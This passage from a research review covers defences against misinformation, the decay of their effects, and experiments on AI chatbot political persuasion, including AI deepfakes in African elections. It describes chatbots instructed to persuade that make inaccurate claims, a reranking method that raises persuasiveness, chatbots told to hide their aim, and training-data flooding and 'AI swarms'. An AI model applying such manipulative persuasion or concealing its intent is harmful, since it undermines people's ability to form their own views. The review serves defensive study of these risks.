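In *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), Ali and Qazi tested a three-minute video on 750 people from low- and middle-income households in Pakistan. The video alone had no effect. When an interviewer also told people which real news stories they had judged wrongly, discernment improved among men and among people with high digital literacy, but the improvement didn't last. The feedback may serve the same purpose as the questions in the Kenyan course, which made people use each lesson before the next one arrived.

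Two other trials had more encouraging results. Bowles and colleagues list an experiment in Brazil by Pereira, Bueno and colleagues (2024) among those in which prebunking made people more sceptical of misinformation. The Reuters Institute's *A WhatsApp course taught older Spaniards to spot misinformation* reports that a course from MediaWise, a programme of the Poynter Institute, worked "to an extent". The course had a similar format to the Kenyan one but a much older audience.

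Democratic Erosion also concludes that literacy training works better for people with more education and digital skill, which would make it less useful for the people who are easiest to mislead. But only three of the nine studies point this way, and only the Pakistani trial compared more and less skilled people directly. The Indian evidence compares an online sample with a rural one, and those groups differ in much more than schooling.

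In the Messenger experiment, by contrast, the interventions had larger effects on people with less digital skill. Both findings could be true if people need some basic familiarity with social media to benefit from a lesson, and those just above that threshold gain the most. Everyone in the Messenger experiment used Facebook, whereas the Indians who got in-person lessons were less educated, and many of them may hardly have used social media. This explanation is a guess, but a trial could test it by recruiting people across the whole range of digital skill.

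### Retained share and half-life

Two measurements are enough to describe decay roughly. If an effect is E₁ at first and E₂ after t days, the retained share is

R = E₂ / E₁

The half-life is the time an effect takes to shrink by half. If the effect loses the same proportion of what is left every day, the half-life is

h = t × ln 2 / ln(1/R)

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested a text that prepared people for a misleading petition, which suggested that scientists disagree about whether humans cause climate change. People who had read the text thought that more scientists agreed than people who hadn't. The difference was 0.74 SD for those who saw the petition straight after the text, 0.38 SD for those who saw it about 8 days later and 0.28 SD for those who saw it about 29 days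 later.

After 29 days, the effect had shrunk from 0.74 to 0.28 SD, or 38% of its initial size, which implies a half-life of about 21 days (29 × 0.693/0.967). After 8 days, 52% remained, which implies a half-life of only 8.5 days. If the effect had kept shrinking at that speed, it would have been about 0.07 SD after 29 days, a quarter of what the researchers found. Instead, it lost only about a quarter of what was left between days 8 and 29. A single half-life is therefore a rough summary that depends heavily on when researchers measure the effect.

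Here are the same calculations for other interventions that researchers measured twice. The game and the video come from Maertens and colleagues. In the game, players produced humorous fake news to learn how manipulation works.

| Intervention | First effect | Later effect | Time between | Retained share | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news game | 0.78 SD | 0.24 SD | 9 days | 31% | 5 days |
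| Vaccine fact-checks, 2021 | 0.16 points | 0.06 points | 2 weeks | 39% | 10 days |
| Text about climate petition | 0.74 SD | 0.28 SD | 29 days | 38% | 21 days |
| Video about emotional manipulation | 0.30 SD | 0.23 SD | 29 days | 78% | 81 days |
| Kenyan text-message courses | −28% | About −25% | About 9 weeks | 88% | 11 months |
| School course in three countries | +33 points | +26 points | 1 year | 79% | 3 years |

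(The raw pass rates for the school course give a retained share of 77% instead.)

The half-lives at the bottom of the table are the least reliable, because a small error in a high retained share changes them a lot. If the Kenyan courses had kept 70% of their effect rather than 88%, their half-life would be four months instead of eleven. Even for the climate text, the 95% confidence interval for the 29-day effect (0.09 to 0.47 SD) is consistent with a half-life of 10 to 44 days.

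Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be only noise. The two interventions whose effects lasted longest taught people over several sessions and had them answer questions, while those whose effects faded fastest took place in one sitting. The interventions also differed in what they taught and whom they reached, so the table can't show that spacing made the effects last longer.

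The effects of fact-checks fade at different rates. Most effects of the 2020 fact-checks in Nigeria, South Africa and two other countries were still detectable after more than two weeks. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* cites an experiment in the United States, Great Britain and Canada in which the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks vanished within weeks. The pandemic may explain the difference, since people in those three countries kept hearing new claims about the virus, but the samples and questions also differed.

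### Boosters and memory

A booster is a second, usually shorter, intervention meant to restore a fading effect. Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people and gave some of them a booster after about nine days. After 29 days, the effect was 0.48 SD among people who had read the climate text twice and 0.28 SD among those who had read it once, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.085).

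In their largest booster experiment, with 2,220 people, some people got one of three boosters after watching a video about emotional manipulation. The table shows how much better they could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones after 29 days than people who had seen none of these videos.

| Booster after about nine days | Effect after 29 days |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 SD |
| The same video again | 0.25 SD |
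| A reminder that misinformation is a threat | 0.26 SD |
| A video repeating how to spot manipulation | 0.44 SD |

Only the video that repeated how to spot manipulation made a visible difference. Maertens and colleagues describe it as retaining 100% of the original effect, but its effect of 0.44 SD is about one and a half times the 0.30 SD measured at the start. The video must have taught people something more, or explained the lesson better, as well as stopping them from forgetting it.

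The researchers conclude that effects fade mainly because people forget. In all of their experiments, people who remembered more of the intervention resisted misinformation better. Rereading the text improved memory by 0.74 SD but did not make people more motivated to defend themselves. The reminder about the threat improved neither memory nor motivation.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. Watching the same video twice improved people's memory at least as much as the new video did (0.33 SD against 0.27 SD), but it protected them much less. Similarly, in the South African trial, paid quizzes greatly improved people's recall of the fact-checks but barely changed their gain in discernment. Doubt about conspiracy theories does fit the memory explanation, because only the people who remembered the fact-checks well became more doubtful. People probably need to remember a lesson to use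 it, but they also have to recognise when it applies.

Surveys can also act as boosters. Maertens and colleagues found that testing people on the lesson right after a video helped the effect last. In the Kenyan trial, participants judged misinformation posts on the last day of the course and again two months later, so someone who took the course but skipped the first survey might have forgotten more. Researchers could check this by surveying a random group of participants only at two months.

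*Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) found only two earlier studies in which a booster that worked through people's social ties prolonged learning. It also warns that regular boosters take substantial resources. That is true of home visits, but a second message to a WhatsApp broadcast list is almost free. Africa Check's fortnightly fact-checks were in effect a series of boosters, but the trial couldn't show what would have happened without the repetition, because everyone who got fact-checks got them on the same schedule. A better design would send everyone the same number of messages but vary the spacing between groups.

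For a single event such as an election, Democratic Erosion recommends delivering short lessons just beforehand. The climate text had lost half its effect after eight days, which suggests delivering the lessons only days before the event.

### Fading, failing and not looking

Democratic Erosion reports that, of six literacy interventions that researchers tested some time later, only the Kenyan courses still had an effect, and it advises planners to expect short-lived effects. But only two of the other five, the Pakistani feedback and the Indian online tips, are known to have had an early effect that could fade. The tips that Indians received in person did nothing even at first. Researchers did not test the training in Gaya or the video in Abidjan until weeks afterwards, so nobody knows whether either worked on the first day. The evidence on fading therefore comes from three early effects,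 two of which faded.

In most African trials, researchers measured the effect early and never measured it again. Everyone in the Zimbabwean trial had received the message within days, which left no comparison group. The Messenger experiment ended minutes after its reminders. In Burkina Faso, interviewers surveyed women while the radio campaign was still on air, so the trial can't show whether women kept using contraception after the spots stopped. These trials don't show how fast the effects faded, so it would be wrong to list them as lasting or short-lived.

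The South African follow-up, combined with the surveys after three and six months of fact-checks, was meant to let Bowles tell whether the benefit builds up, levels off or disappears. Until its results appear, the longest African follow-up of a defence against online misinformation is the Kenyan one, at 7 to 11 weeks.

### Why the true effects may be smaller

Journals and researchers tend to favour clear results, so studies that find no effect may go unpublished. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, raises this possibility for literacy interventions. Publication bias is worst when trials are small. Suppose an intervention improves discernment by 0.06 SD, and many teams each test it on 1,000 people. The standard error is about 0.063 SD, so a result is statistically significant only if it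 reaches 0.124 SD. About one team in six would get such a result by luck. If only those teams publish, every published effect will be at least twice the true one.

Counting positive studies is a poor way to tell which effects repeat. *From emergence to amplification* cites a review by Heley and colleagues of 115 publications from 2017 to 2022, with 76 positive results, 17 null and 68 mixed. These total 161, so the review must have counted some publications more than once. Only about a tenth of the results are null, which is suspiciously few given how small the effects are in large trials.

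The African literature is somewhat better protected against publication bias, because its researchers usually register trials in advance and have published several disappointing results, including those for warning labels and the Ivorian video. Two registered trials, the influencer trial and the South African follow-up, still have no public results, perhaps because they found no effect or because the teams are slow.

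Some studies would be too weak to interpret even without publication bias. *Pilot Study Suggests Online Media Literacy Programming Reduces Belief in False News* (2021) reports that 58.3% of Indonesians who visited and engaged with a literacy website could identify false headlines, compared with 42.4% of a control group. People who work through a literacy website were probably better at this already, so the 16-point gap can't be attributed to the lessons. Results for the Kenyan course may have a milder version of this problem if its more careless participants dropped out. About 9,000 people took part, but Democratic Erosion's summary lists a sample of 5,316, so as many as 41% may have left.

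Nearly all of these results also depend on what people told researchers. In Ali and Qazi's Pakistani sample, 96% used WhatsApp and only 11% used open platforms such as Twitter, so the team could not observe sharing. Researchers would face the same problem in most places where these defences would matter. Among the African trials with published results, only two measured a main outcome without asking anyone, one using clinic records in Burkina Faso and the other using reposts on X. No one has yet repeated either trial.

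## Experiments and field observations on AI persuasion

A ten-minute text conversation with a chatbot can move people's stated political opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly two-fifths of that change remains a month later. Researchers measured this in surveys, mostly in Britain, with people who had agreed to take part. By contrast, the documented uses of AI in African elections and conflicts since 2024 are mostly fake recordings, videos and images posted publicly, and no one appears to have measured how much they changed what people believed.

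### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments, on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, from 0 to 100. They then talked by text with one of 19 AI models, which the researchers had told to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. A 10-point effect means the average rose from, say, 50 to 60, not that 10% of people changed sides.

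The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had an effect 2.9 points, or 41%, larger than a 200-word message written by the same model, which implies about 10 and 7 points respectively. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction or for tailored messages over a generic message in the United States. The British experiments were much larger and so better able to detect a difference of this size.

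The table shows how much several changes added to a chatbot's effect.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (downloadable models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | +0.4 |

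In the second row, the researchers trained a model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. For each reply, the chatbot sent whichever of at least 12 candidates had the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the best model, or the cooperation of the company that makes it. Tailoring messages to the individual, a common public worry, added very little.

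Most of these gains came with an increase in factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the researchers pushed for persuasion. The newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. At one fact-check per inaccurate claim, the 39 or so that Africa Check sent each South African participant over six months would cover about six such conversations.

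The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. Models probably make these errors because they produce so many claims so quickly, though a propagandist has no reason to remove them.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about candidates moved less than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages before the 2024 election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Political advertising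 usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

The chatbots were more persuasive with people who opposed their candidate. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a shift of almost four points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. It reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 and 2,118 people. American voters may have moved less because they had already heard a lot about both candidates, but the experiments can't test that.

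Some of the vote-choice figures are larger than the effect of a single chatbot because they compare people who talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates. Canadians who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to one supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The first group had moved by 5.0 points from their own answers before the conversation.

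Facts made the chatbot more persuasive here too. Under the standard instructions, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share who would vote for Poilievre by 7.2 points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gain was 2.5 points. The chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The gap was 22.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale in the United States and much smaller in Canada and Poland. An AI model did the fact-checking, but a panel of Democrats and Republicans on average agreed with its verdict on all 80 statements they reviewed.

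It isn't entirely clear what the participants thought they were talking to. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But the study's supplement shows that the researchers told the Americans the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. People who suspect a campaign's motives may well be harder to persuade.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

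*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with skilled people arguing the same positions to 6,923 online survey-takers. The AI systems moved participants by 13.9 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. Another eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, raised their result to 9.7. None of the 275 people assessed individually matched the AI's average.

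The AI probably had an advantage over the coached debaters because it wrote faster. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so the researchers can't tell from it which matters most. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt the other side had made things up.

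Stated opinions may be a poor guide to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on a website. A seven-minute conversation with a chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in a second. Telling the chatbot to argue with facts was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the weakest for getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of strategies).

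The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. However, they compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in one study and 8 in the other, and signing varied little between versions, so they could have missed a modest correlation. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

### How much remains

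Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the 2025 study about the same issues a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained, a half-life of about three weeks. The protective effect of the text that prepared people for a misleading climate petition had almost the same half-life, with 38% left after 29 days. On this evidence, persuasion and protection fade at similar speeds.

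The 2026 comparison with human experts has the longest follow-up. After five to ten months, most often about ten, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. With a constant half-life of three weeks, no measurable effect would have remained, so the decay seems to slow, as it did for the climate text. The models and issues differed between the two studies, so this comparison is rough. A small effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers.

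Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the American election effect persisted for a month. That figure is less reliable than it sounds because of how Lin and colleagues calculated it. They checked how well each person's change of opinion straight after the conversation predicted their change at the follow-up. But people's answers vary a little at random from one survey to the next. Someone whose real opinion is 60 might answer 55, then 61, then 59. They would seem to have moved up 6 points straight after the conversation and 4 points by the follow-up, so the first change would help to predict the second even if the chatbot had done nothing. If this random variation were as large as the variation in the chatbots' effects, the method would give a figure of about a third even when the whole effect had disappeared. Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, but they added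 random variation only to the final answer, so the test couldn't reveal this problem.

Comparing people who had talked to one chatbot with people who had talked to the opposing one avoids this problem. By that measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the result was not statistically significant, so the true share could easily be zero.

| Experiment | Participants | Newest models tested | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
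|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy issues (2025) | 76,977 in the UK | GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 | GPT-4o with web search | 2 to 3 points | 26% left after a month, not significant |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | GPT, DeepSeek and (in Canada) Llama models | Up to 10 points among opponents | No follow-up |
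| Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts (2026) | 6,923 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 13.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions (2026) | 14,779 in the UK | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signing | No follow-up |

All of these models are older than the ones in use in late 2026, which are probably somewhat more persuasive. The 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart shows that a company can make a model more persuasive without intending to.

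None of these experiments took place in an African country or used an African language. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an analysis of risks for African democracies, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out that models still perform much worse in African languages than in English. This could make a chatbot less convincing in Bambara, for example, but it also weakens the automated tools that moderators and fact-checkers use in that language. A propagandist can also get around the problem by hiring a local speaker or writing in French. A chatbot that knows little about a country's politics may also make more false claims about it.

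### What people have made with AI in African politics

During South Africa's 2024 election, uMkhonto weSizwe, the new party of former president Jacob Zuma, spread a fake video in which Donald Trump appeared to endorse it. The German broadcaster DW cites a study that found this was the most-shared AI content of the campaign. In Senegal, a four-minute fake recording presented as a news commentary from the French broadcasters RFI and France 24 appeared on TikTok and WhatsApp in February 2025. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, the recording cast doubt on a report by the country's public auditor and spread quickly across several platforms and messaging groups.

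Both fakes used a false source cue, a tactic that researchers have hardly tested in African countries. The Senegalese recording is harder to counter because it also spread through WhatsApp groups, where Meta's warning labels don't apply.

Some of the fakes are fairly harmless. Forus' *When Democracy Gets Deepfaked* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, announcing a plan to buy Chelsea football club. People shared it thousands of times, a small number in a country of more than 200 million. Nigeria votes again in early 2027, and allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026) reports growing doubts about whether the country's institutions are ready.

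Governments and their supporters use AI tools too. In Ethiopia, AI-generated images, videos, voices and songs promoting the country's claim to a Red Sea port have circulated on X and TikTok. Schroeder and colleagues report that former officials and pro-government accounts helped spread some of them. They also cite a 2024 report on a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI to post on X. Much of this material is better described as propaganda than as misinformation, because content such as a song about the sea makes no checkable claim.

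Share and view counts measure exposure at best. No one appears to have compared the beliefs of people who saw one of these fakes with those of similar people who didn't. The nearest evidence is the comments on the fake recording of Sudan's army chief, most of which were distrustful.

The list of known cases is also biased. Journalists and fact-checkers find fakes that are public and either popular or badly made. They are much less likely to find a convincing voice note in a family group, and they could not see a private conversation between a voter and a chatbot.

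### Paying for attention and winning it

The experiments and the documented campaigns differ most in how they get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk to a chatbot, and conversations with the strongest models lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign has to get strangers to start such a conversation and stay in it. The researchers expect this to be the main obstacle to persuasion outside a survey.

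The intention-to-treat effect depends on how many of the people contacted have the conversation. If 1% of the people a campaign contacts have a full conversation, and each of them moves by 12.9 points, the average change across everyone contacted is 0.13 points. Ten months later it would be 0.02 points. To move a whole population's average by one point, about 8% of the population would have to have the conversation.

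The trials in African countries suggest that it would be difficult to get 8% of people to have a political argument with a chatbot. South Africans who got written fact-checks clicked only about 11% of the links, and reading an article is much less work than arguing about politics. In the Messenger experiment, 43% of the people who had agreed to take part left before the researchers assigned them to a group, despite the offer of airtime. Only 36% of people in the African region used the internet in 2025, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union that Schroeder and colleagues cite, so most people there couldn't talk to an online chatbot.

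Still, a campaign could get around the problem by aiming at its own supporters, who are the easiest people to draw into a conversation. The petition results suggest that they are also the most likely to act, and Lin and colleagues found something similar for voting. Among Americans who weren't already certain to vote, those who talked to a chatbot on their own side rated their likelihood of voting four to five points higher than those who talked to the other side's chatbot. Getting supporters to vote is ordinary politics, but the same method could recruit people for a march or an attack on a rival group.

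Another way is to influence chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever shapes the answers has a ready audience. According to Schroeder and colleagues, governments and their allies have already tried to do this by flooding the web with material for AI models to learn from. They also cite research in which extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media made downloadable models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions.

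### Cheaper old tactics or a new problem

One view is that AI mainly makes it cheaper to do what propagandists already did, and the African cases fit it well. Forged endorsements and fake news bulletins don't require AI, and the video that set off deadly violence in Abidjan was a genuine recording with a false caption. *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa* (Benabid, 2026) describes synthetic content as a multiplier of existing tensions rather than a separate problem. *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a warning from the digital researcher Tom Gshlain, at a South African event, that cheap tools let people deceive large numbers of others with very realistic fakes. But cheaper production doesn't guarantee more influence. Schroeder and colleagues describe a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it started using AI, and readers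 in a survey experiment found them no less credible. Those readers had no more time for propaganda than before, however, so some of the extra articles probably competed with each other.

The other view is that conversation changes the problem, because a chatbot, unlike a forged video, can answer objections. Until recently only people could do this, and their time was expensive. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once and was twice as persuasive as the canvassers. Its reach is limited by how many people will talk to it rather than by labour.

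Schroeder and colleagues worry about malicious AI swarms, which the persuasion experiments didn't test. They define these as groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate with each other and adjust their behaviour to people's reactions. Such a group could make an opinion look popular without arguing for it. If Glennerster and colleagues are right that disapproving callers on the radio discouraged women in Burkina Faso from using contraception, a few hundred fake neighbours could influence people in the same way, without long conversations.

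There is no clear evidence that anyone has run a fully autonomous swarm at scale. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with AI writing and translating while local people supply the accounts, judgement and knowledge of the audience. Ethiopia already has the human part of such an operation in a government-organised "media army" of paid activists and influencers. According to the same analysis, people with internet access include the journalists, officials and religious leaders whose views reach everyone else through radio and word of mouth. A campaign that fooled only them could reach listeners who have never been online.

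For now, the cost-saving view fits the African evidence better, but that evidence is limited to what people could see. The experiments show that persuasive dialogue works on people who take part in it, but not how many would take part without pay. Researchers could find out by having an openly identified chatbot message a random sample of WhatsApp users, then counting how many reply and measuring how long they keep chatting.

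## Which defences carry over to AI persuasion

Researchers in African countries have mostly tested defences against messages that someone writes once and other people forward. AI can also produce thousands of differently worded messages, copy a person's voice, or answer every objection in a conversation. No published trial in an African country appears to have tested a defence against any of these, so the direct evidence comes mostly from the United States and Britain. It suggests that corrections still work when false claims keep returning, that a short warning can cut a chatbot's influence by a quarter to a half, and that labels that only say "AI" do almost nothing.

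### One correction for many versions of a claim

Correcting specific claims is the defence with the strongest support in the African trials, but AI makes it harder by producing so many claims. Africa Check's three fact-checks a fortnight come to 78 a year, about as many checkable claims as a persuasive chatbot made in six average conversations in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026).

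Fact-checkers don't need to check everything, though, because a thousand AI-written messages may tell the same few stories. Suppose that 1,000 false stories circulate in a year, each in many versions, and that the second most popular story gets half the audience of the first, the third gets a third, and so on, which is a common pattern for popularity. If fact-checkers pick the top 78, they cover 8% of the stories but 66% of what people see. If AI instead lets propagandists write a separate story for every small group, so that all 1,000 have equal audiences, 78 fact-checks cover only 8% of what people see. These figures are invented, but they show that the number of versions matters much less than how concentrated audiences are on a few stories.

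For now, a lot of misinformation is repetitive. allAfrica's *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (2026), an analysis of fact-checking in four African countries, describes the same false stories returning every couple of years, such as a claim that someone rigged an election before anyone had voted, or an old video of violence presented as new. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, genuine images with false captions were the most common kind of visual misinformation that 49 fact-checking organisations dealt with in 2026, ahead of AI-generated images. Fact-checkers can prepare for recurring stories. For example, one message before each election could explain how the rigging story usually goes, which would both prebunk and correct it.

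A single correction covers many versions of a message only if they share a false factual claim and people recognise it in new wording. Corrections can undo AI persuasion when both conditions hold. Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories that their American participants were unsure about, and belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a second conversation, an AI told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the AI in the second conversation had access to exactly what was said in the first, and participants received the correction immediately. A fact-checker can't see a private conversation, and their correction would arrive days later, if at all.

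A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Because each of those facts is true, fact-checkers have to address the conclusion and supply the missing context, which takes longer and is harder to fit into one sentence on WhatsApp.

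### Judging claims that are fluent or true

Training in discernment should in principle help people judge new claims without a new message for each one. The African evidence for it is modest, and the gains were largest where courses taught people to spot specific tricks, such as misleading graphs or imitation news sites. That is a problem for defending against AI persuasion, because a chatbot conversation may contain none of these tricks.

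People are also poor judges of a fluent argument. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the arguments of the chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory as stronger than those of the chatbot debunking one (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). They also found the promoting chatbot more collaborative, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade. These are correlations, so they don't show that practice with chatbots would protect people.

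The emotions course, which did best in Kenya, teaches a "stop and think" rule that depends on noticing a strong feeling. That should still help with an AI-generated video of an attack or a cloned voice calling for revenge, but a polite chatbot that lists facts may not set off a strong feeling. The rule might carry over to such chatbots if the trigger were a situation instead, for example "stop and think whenever someone you don't know is trying to change your mind". Nobody seems to have tested this.

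Training can also make people doubt true content, as a few of the South African podcast listeners' answers suggested. AI makes this problem worse, because once people learn that any recording could be fake, a politician caught on tape can dismiss the tape as fake, as Mubarak Ardol did in Sudan. Courses that prepare people for AI therefore need to include genuine recordings and accurate AI answers in their tests, in roughly the proportion in which people encounter them.

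### Warnings about intent, and labels that say "AI"

The most promising direct tests are of short warnings before a conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each talked to a chatbot that tried to shift their view on a political topic. Some first read a warning of fewer than 60 words that AI models can sound confident without being balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side.

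The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), but that figure depends on how the researchers combined the experiments. The warning reduced the change by about 2.1 points, and the average change without it was 8.4 points, which would make the cut a quarter. The 8.4 is very uncertain and may include some change that the chatbot didn't cause, because the AI usually argued against people's starting position and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle by themselves. The warning probably removed between a quarter and a half of the effect.

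A separate British experiment makes the larger figure more believable. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no disclosure, one saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and one saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

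| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label plus persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though 98% of those who saw it remembered it. This may be partly because it told people nothing new, as at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. But a label can also fail when people believe it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment with written policy messages, about 95% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it, yet it didn't change their attitudes, their judgement of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it. People seem to care about what an argument says and what its sender wants, and not much about whether a machine wrote it.

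This matters for regulation because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Neither experiment tested labels on fake recordings, which instead tell people that an event didn't happen. The nearest African evidence comes from warning labels on false posts in Kenya and Nigeria, which had no detectable effect on sharing.

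Propagandists won't disclose their chatbot's instructions, but Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning worked about as well as one that also revealed which side the AI would argue for. Anyone can send a general warning, including a fact-checker, a teacher or a radio host. Such a warning is also about as long as the messages people would read in the South African trial, and it doesn't need a link.

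Participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, and nobody has measured whether it works a week later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that disclosures lose force as people get used to them, so a warning repeated every fortnight might become less effective. People who saw the chatbot's instructions felt colder towards it and supported stronger penalties against the campaign, and a health ministry's honest vaccination chatbot might get the same reaction. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether the warning also makes people resist a chatbot that is telling the truth.

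### Trusted senders and copied faces

The WhatsApp trials in Zimbabwe and Sierra Leone couldn't show how much a familiar sender helped. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* reports a field experiment in India that comes closer. Women with little schooling watched a 12-minute AI-generated video in Hindi correcting beliefs about health. The two versions of the video differed only in whether the presenter looked like a local woman or a Western woman.

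The local-looking presenter improved beliefs by 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1, against 0.06 for the Western-looking one, and the advantage was still there three weeks later. The advantage was largest for beliefs that neighbours reinforce, such as blaming women for infertility, and negligible for gaps in knowledge about vaccines. It also disappeared on claims that interviewers hadn't raised before the video. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of a local presenter, because a Western-looking woman speaking Hindi isn't really neutral and may have struck viewers as odd.

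This is both encouraging and alarming for African campaigns. A health organisation could write one script and give it a presenter for each region without filming anyone. Someone spreading a rumour that a vaccine causes infertility could do the same. It is now easy to copy a face, an accent, or the voice of a particular pastor or radio host.

An account is harder to copy than a voice. Subscribers who have saved Kubatana's number have good reason to believe that a message from that contact is genuine, because even a perfect imitation of the director's voice would come from another number. Organisations could teach subscribers to trust the saved contact and to treat voice notes from any other number as unconfirmed. This stops working once someone forwards the message, because forwarding hides the original sender.

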